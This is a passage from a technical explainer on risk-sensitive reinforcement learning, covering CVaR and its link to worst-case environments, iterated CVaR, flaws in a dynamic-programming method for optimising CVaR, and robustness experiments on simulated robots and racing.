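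The standard deviation reflects those failures, but it also penalises unusually high scores. A policy that scores 80 with probability 0.9 and 180 with probability 0.1 has the same mean and standard deviation as the risky policy. It therefore has the same bound of 60, although it never scores below 80.

### Four algorithms on two simulated robots

Flageat and colleagues compared SAC and TD3 with two evolution strategies, ES and R-ES, which test many random variations of a network's parameters and move towards those that score well. ES optimises only for a high return, while R-ES gives equal weight to a high average return over 32 attempts and a low standard deviation.

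Every algorithm was trained with ten seeds on Ant, a four-legged robot, and on HalfCheetah, and each final policy was tested with 256 rollouts. The table gives results for Ant with random starting states and no added noise. The last three rows are lower confidence bounds.

| | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | **7,269** | 4,796 | 5,306 | 5,156 |
| MAD | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 | **0.11** |
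| Bound with MAD, α = 2,000 | 3,646 | 2,394 | 4,627 | **4,865** |
| Bound with IQR, α = 20 | **5,482** | 1,736 | 4,803 | 4,852 |
| Bound with standard deviation, α = 2 | **5,722** | 3,199 | 5,202 | 5,115 |

SAC had the highest average return and the widest spread by MAD, while the evolution strategies had lower returns but varied less. Chan and colleagues similarly found that SAC and TD3 learned well but were relatively inconsistent across rollouts. Flageat and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour steady policies because they judge a policy by the average score of its slightly altered copies.

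Flageat and colleagues report similar trends with all three measures of spread. SAC loses more than the evolution strategies in every case, but a user would choose R-ES based on the MAD row and SAC based on either of the last two rows.

The last row also implies that SAC's standard deviation was roughly 770 points, hundreds of times its MAD. This estimate is rough because the table averages over seeds. Most attempts probably scored within a few points of one another while a small number scored far lower, as with the risky policy.

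A multiplier as large as 2,000 also makes the bound hard to interpret. When Flageat and colleagues added noise to Ant's actions, SAC averaged 6,752 points but had a bound of −231,613, which is useful only for ranking. They note that α is easier to interpret when the average and the spread are on the same scale.

The evolution strategies had less of an advantage on HalfCheetah, where TD3 had a lower MAD than ES under four of the five kinds of noise. A useless policy can also have a low MAD. With noise in the policy's own parameters, R-ES on Ant had a MAD of 0.00 and an average return of 6.

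A policy with steady returns can also vary in its behaviour. Flageat and colleagues recorded how long each of the robot's feet touched the ground and measured how much this varied between rollouts. On Ant, R-ES was consistent in both return and gait. ES had a markedly less consistent gait on HalfCheetah than on Ant.

### Why bad luck resembles a worse environment

A policy's worst attempts in one environment also say something about its average return in others. If a robot slips on one attempt in ten, its failures show what would happen more often on a wetter floor. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this idea into an equation. It uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns. (This α is a fraction of attempts, unlike the multiplier in the lower confidence bound.)

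The CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form. Let Z be the return, and let ξ be a number that multiplies the probability of each possible attempt. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

An imaginary opponent may make any attempt up to 1/α times as likely, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. To lower the average as far as possible, the opponent multiplies the probabilities of the worst attempts by 1/α, beginning with the very worst. The new probabilities of the worst fraction α add up to α × 1/α = 1, so every other attempt gets probability 0. The lowest possible average is therefore the average of the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR.

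Let α be 0.2. Half of the risky policy's worst fifth of attempts score 0 and the other half score 100, so its CVaR is 50. In the dual form, the opponent can make failure five times as likely, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and also gives a mean of 50. If the steady policy's returns follow a bell curve, its CVaR is about 73.

The next step is to get from the probabilities of whole attempts to those of single transitions. With a fixed policy, the probability of an attempt is the product of its transition probabilities:

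P(s₁ | s₀) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s_T | s_{T−1})

If an altered environment multiplies these by δ₁, δ₂, … δ_T, the probability of the whole attempt changes by the factor δ₁δ₂…δ_T. This product takes the place of ξ. Its average is 1 because the altered probabilities still add up to 1. Limiting the product to 1/α therefore gives the result:

CVaR_α(return) = lowest expected return over all altered environments in which δ₁δ₂…δ_T ≤ 1/α for every attempt

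The equation works in both directions only if outcomes in the altered environment can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. Suppose a robot makes two pickups per attempt, each succeeds half the time and earns 1 point, and the robot returns to the same state in between. The worst three-quarters of attempts average 2/3. To lower the mean to 2/3, the altered environment must make the second pickup fail every time after a success and half the time after a failure. If the second pickup can't depend on the first, the lowest mean within the budget is 5/6.

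Chow and colleagues write each multiplier as if it depended only on the step and the two states involved, but equality does not always hold under that restriction. The CVaR is still a lower limit in such cases, because the opponent has fewer options in an environment without memory.

### Wet days again

The earlier example of a fast and a slow action shows how to use this limit. Suppose a planner has only the failure probabilities for dry days. On wet days, failure at each step is twice as likely with the fast action and 1.5 times as likely with the slow one. A failure ends the task, so it can happen only once per attempt, and no attempt is more than twice as likely on a wet day as on a dry one. A CVaR with α = 0.5 therefore covers the change.

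| | Average on dry days | CVaR on dry days, worst half | Average on wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast action | 52.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Slow action | 50.8 | 41.9 | 47.2 |

Each wet-day average must be above the corresponding CVaR, because the budget also allows worse changes than rain. A planner that maximised the CVaR would choose the same slow action as the robust planner, without needing any data from wet days.

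### A budget for each step

Osogami proved a related result in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), three years before Chow and colleagues, for a different measure of risk, the iterated CVaR. To calculate it, one starts at the end of the task, takes the CVaR over the possible last transitions, and repeats this at each earlier step with the values just obtained. Osogami showed that choosing a policy by this measure is equivalent to solving a robust Markov decision process in which every transition probability can rise to 1/α times its nominal value. That uncertainty set is rectangular, so the opponent gets a new budget at each step.

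Suppose a robot delivers ten parcels worth 10 points each and loses each one independently with probability 0.1. Its mean score is 90. With α = 0.2, the ordinary CVaR is 75.8, because the robot loses about 2.4 parcels on average in the worst fifth of attempts. The iterated CVaR is calculated as if every loss were five times as likely, which lowers the score to 50.

Chow and colleagues describe the iterated measure as very conservative, since the worst can happen at every step. The measure is very conservative for the parcels, but not for every task. Suppose a drone earns 100 for completing a round trip, and each leg fails with probability 0.1. With α = 0.2, the iterated measure raises both failure probabilities to 0.5, so the expected return is 25. The ordinary CVaR is only 5, because the opponent has a single budget for the whole trip. By making a safe first leg less likely, it can then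 make failure on the second leg nine times as likely.

In an older approach, the agent minimises the average of an exponential function of its total cost, so that very high costs count disproportionately. Osogami also proved that this is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can change the probabilities without a fixed limit but is penalised for moving them away from their nominal values. H-infinity control uses a similar penalty for large disturbances.

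### Changes that the CVaR does not cover

The opponent can only multiply probabilities, and zero times any number is zero. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* that the changes therefore affect only events that already have some chance of happening. A longer pole in cart-pole makes transitions that are impossible with the normal one, so even a perfect CVaR on the normal pole guarantees nothing about the longer one.

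The A2C policies that Gaya and colleagues tested are a real example. With a heavy pole, practically every attempt reached the maximum of 200, so the CVaR was about 200 for any reasonable α. Yet most attempts with a long pole went badly. If the heavy pole had been the nominal environment, even the worst attempts there would not have revealed this weakness.

Rare events are only partly covered. If a change in the environment raises the probability of a failure from 0.001 to 0.2, the budget must be at least 200 to cover it, so α must be 0.005 or less. In a test with 256 rollouts, the worst 0.5% is about one rollout.

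Small changes to every step can also exceed the budget. If the robot became twice as likely to lose each parcel, losing all ten would become 1,024 times as likely, so the equation guarantees a lower limit only for α below 0.001. The CVaR therefore suits a single accident better than wear that makes every movement slightly worse.

None of this concerns variation between training runs. The CVaR of a policy's returns describes only that policy, so a user who tests B's first policy learns nothing about B's second one. A researcher can calculate a CVaR across runs, as Chan and colleagues do, but the imaginary opponent would then make unlucky seeds more common rather than change the environment.

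### Errors in a popular way of optimising the CVaR

Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy is easy, but finding the policy with the highest CVaR is harder because the best action may depend on earlier events. A robot that has already lost several parcels, for example, may need to act differently from one that has lost none. Chow and colleagues proposed a method that adds a risk level to the state to record how the opponent has used the budget so far, then works backwards from the end of the task, as in ordinary dynamic programming. They claimed that it found the best policy for every α at once, and many later papers built on it.

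Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail however finely the risk levels are divided. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the task starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise wins 100. The second state always pays 10.

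If the agent gambles, the worst half of attempts consists of the 20% that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, so the CVaR is −14. With the safe action, every attempt in the worst half earns 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. The agent should choose a policy first, and the opponent should then spend the budget in the most harmful way. The method instead lets the action depend on how the opponent has divided the budget between the two starting states. If the opponent makes the first state certain, the gamble is worth 40. If both states stay equally likely, the opponent can make the gamble's losses more common, and the safe action is better, with a mean of 5, compared with −5 for the gamble. For every division, one of the two actions gives at least 4, but no single choice of action gives at least 4 for all of them.

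Godbout and Durand proved that this method never underestimates a policy's CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, which is worse for a user who wants to avoid accidents than making it look riskier. They also found a task in which no single policy of this kind is best for every α. For α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best policies reach the same state with the same risk level, but each must take a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest.

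These findings don't invalidate the equality between CVaR and worst-case return, because it concerns a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also gave a new proof that the calculation with risk levels is correct for a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. The findings don't affect methods that record the reward collected so far instead of a risk level, although researchers have considered these methods inefficient because the accumulated reward can take a very wide range of values.

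### Tests in altered environments

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that crosses a grid with 80 obstacles. Each move has a 5% chance of going in a random direction. Using the same map, they planned one policy to minimize the average cost of all attempts and another to minimize the average cost of the costliest 11%. They then shifted obstacles at random by one cell and ran each policy 400 times, on 20 altered maps.

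The ordinary policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse one 5 times. On successful trips, the risk-averse policy's cost was only 4% higher. The flaw in the planning method doesn't undermine this comparison, because the failure counts come from running both policies on the altered maps.

However, the equation doesn't explain the result. An obstacle that moves into an empty cell creates a collision that was impossible on the original map, and no budget covers such collisions. The risk-averse policy probably kept away from obstacles in case of a random move, and the extra distance also protected it when the obstacles shifted.

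Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) reported a similar benefit on a simulated racetrack in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their driver had ten estimates of each action's value and, during training, avoided actions whose estimates varied widely. In some versions, a second agent took control for one step in every eleven and tried to cause a crash. When training included a risk term based on the variation in estimates, this opponent preferred actions with high variation.

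The table gives the average penalty for crashes and getting stuck, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Tested without disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances, with risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Opponent, with risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

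The risk term helped in every column, most of all for drivers trained against an opponent. But there it also changed the opponent, so the improvement may have come from harder training. The first two rows show the risk term's effect on the driver alone. In those rows, the penalty fell by more than half under random disturbances but hardly changed against a trained opponent. Pan and colleagues give no spread across seeds for these figures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

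Their risk term also differs from the CVaR because it measures the spread of ten estimates rather than the spread of outcomes. The estimates can be close together for a gamble that the driver has tried thousands of times, even if its outcome varies widely, and far apart for an unfamiliar action that always has the same result. The experiment is therefore evidence that avoiding poorly understood actions can improve robustness, but it does not test the equality between CVaR and worst-case return.
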